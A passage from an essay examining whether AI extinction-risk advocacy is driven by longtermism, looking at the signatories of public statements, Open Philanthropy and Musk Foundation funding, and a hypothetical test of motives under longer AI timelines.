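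Later coalitions were even broader. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Its signatories included Hinton and Bengio, as well as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. Bannon and Rice have little in common politically with each other or with effective altruism.

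The number of signatories with longtermist ties depends on what counts as a tie. Few would probably call themselves longtermists, but many more might have accepted a grant from a longtermist funder, attended a conference it paid for, or worked with somebody who had. Under Torres's looser definition, a link to more than one of the seven ideologies is enough. Counting contacts instead of self-described longtermists would make the same coalition look like a longtermist project rather than one independent of longtermism.

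The signatories also do not do most of the work. In listing objections to her own proposal, Zabel admitted that a surprisingly large share of the people doing useful work on existential risk had come to it through effective altruism. In 2022 she knew of relatively few full-time workers who had joined because of the danger alone, though she thought this was less true by 2023. So around the time of the pause letter, most of the famous signatories came from outside effective altruism, while the organisations behind them drew heavily on the movement.

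### Who paid for the field

Funding links the near-term warnings to longtermism more firmly than anyone's statements do. Berger's 2024 review names the Center for AI Safety as an Open Philanthropy grantee and counts the extinction statement among the year's successes. The statement came out less than three weeks after his previous review mentioned the "Longtermism portfolio". Other grantees contributed to the British AI summit and President Biden's executive order. Berger thought policymakers would have been slower to act without his organisation's early support.

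The Future of Life Institute has a weaker link of the same kind through the Musk Foundation, its largest listed donor in 2021. Musk had endorsed MacAskill's book on longtermism, and MacAskill wrote in his comment on Alexander's post that the endorsement had led to some of the criticism of the book.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed and co-authors, traces the origins of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety, which together united several communities. It then describes four ways the resulting community developed and spread these ideas: online community-building, including careers advice and web forums; AI forecasting; research papers; and prize competitions.

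Cotra wrote her forecast for Open Philanthropy, Alexander and Zabel argued about wording on the movement's forum, and Bates estimated the risk for an essay contest. Berger's 2023 review lists the careers organisation 80,000 Hours under "effective altruism community growth (with a focus on longtermism)", along with Asterisk, the magazine that published Brennan's reply to Torres. The warnings and the defence of them often relied on the same funding, though that doesn't make the reply wrong.

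Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building* reports that the team responsible for such grants has made more than 1,270 grants worth over $440 million. It also gives the team's old longtermist name.

This evidence strongly supports the claim that the same institutions stayed in place. It also fits the idea that newcomers picked up concepts such as existential risk from a field that longtermists had paid to build. It is much weaker evidence of concealment, because a longtermist funder can pay someone who cares only about people alive today. Berger said his grantees and staff disagreed profoundly about how likely catastrophes are, but they could disagree about that and still share a moral outlook.

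### What longer timelines would reveal

MacAskill worries about recruits who would leave if AI progress slowed. A similar scenario can also be used to test motives. Suppose everyone became convinced that dangerous AI was much further away than they had thought. The table gives the value of cutting the probability of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, using rough guesses about how many of today's eight billion people would live to see each date and an invented future population of one quadrillion.

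| When the catastrophe would happen | People alive today who would still be living | Expected lives saved, counting only them | Expected lives saved, counting future people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 10 years | 7.4 billion | 740,000 | About 100 billion |
| In 60 years | 3 billion | 300,000 | About 100 billion |
| In 120 years | Almost none | Almost none | About 100 billion |

Someone who cares only about people alive today should lose much of their interest in AI risk if the expected danger moves from 10 years away to 60, and nearly all of it if the danger moves to 120. A longtermist's reason to act would hardly change. So if people and organisations that now talk about near-term danger kept spending as much on the far future after such a delay, critics could reasonably conclude that the danger to people alive today had never been their main concern.

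The test is less simple in practice, because a longtermist might leave AI for pandemics if pandemics had become the more urgent threat to future generations. An observer would have to check whether people still worked for the far future, rather than whether they still worked on AI. Someone who cared about their grandchildren might stay in AI for a while without being a longtermist, and others would stay because they had spent ten years becoming experts.

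Nobody has been able to run the test, because forecasts have mostly moved closer since 2020. A closer date gives both kinds of people a reason to work harder on AI, so their behaviour looks the same. Even the later dates on Metaculus in 2026 were well within most people's lifetimes.

Critics could run a weaker test now by looking at projects that make sense almost entirely for the sake of future generations, such as refuges for a few survivors. MacAskill's comment mentions another, which is preventing people from using well-controlled AI to make bad values permanent. He thinks such use could destroy much of the future's worth without killing anyone. Critics could compare what Open Philanthropy and similar funders spent on these projects before and after they changed their labels in 2023. If that spending held steady while the funders' public explanations mentioned only people alive today,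 it would be better evidence for the rebranding charge than anything the funders have written about names.
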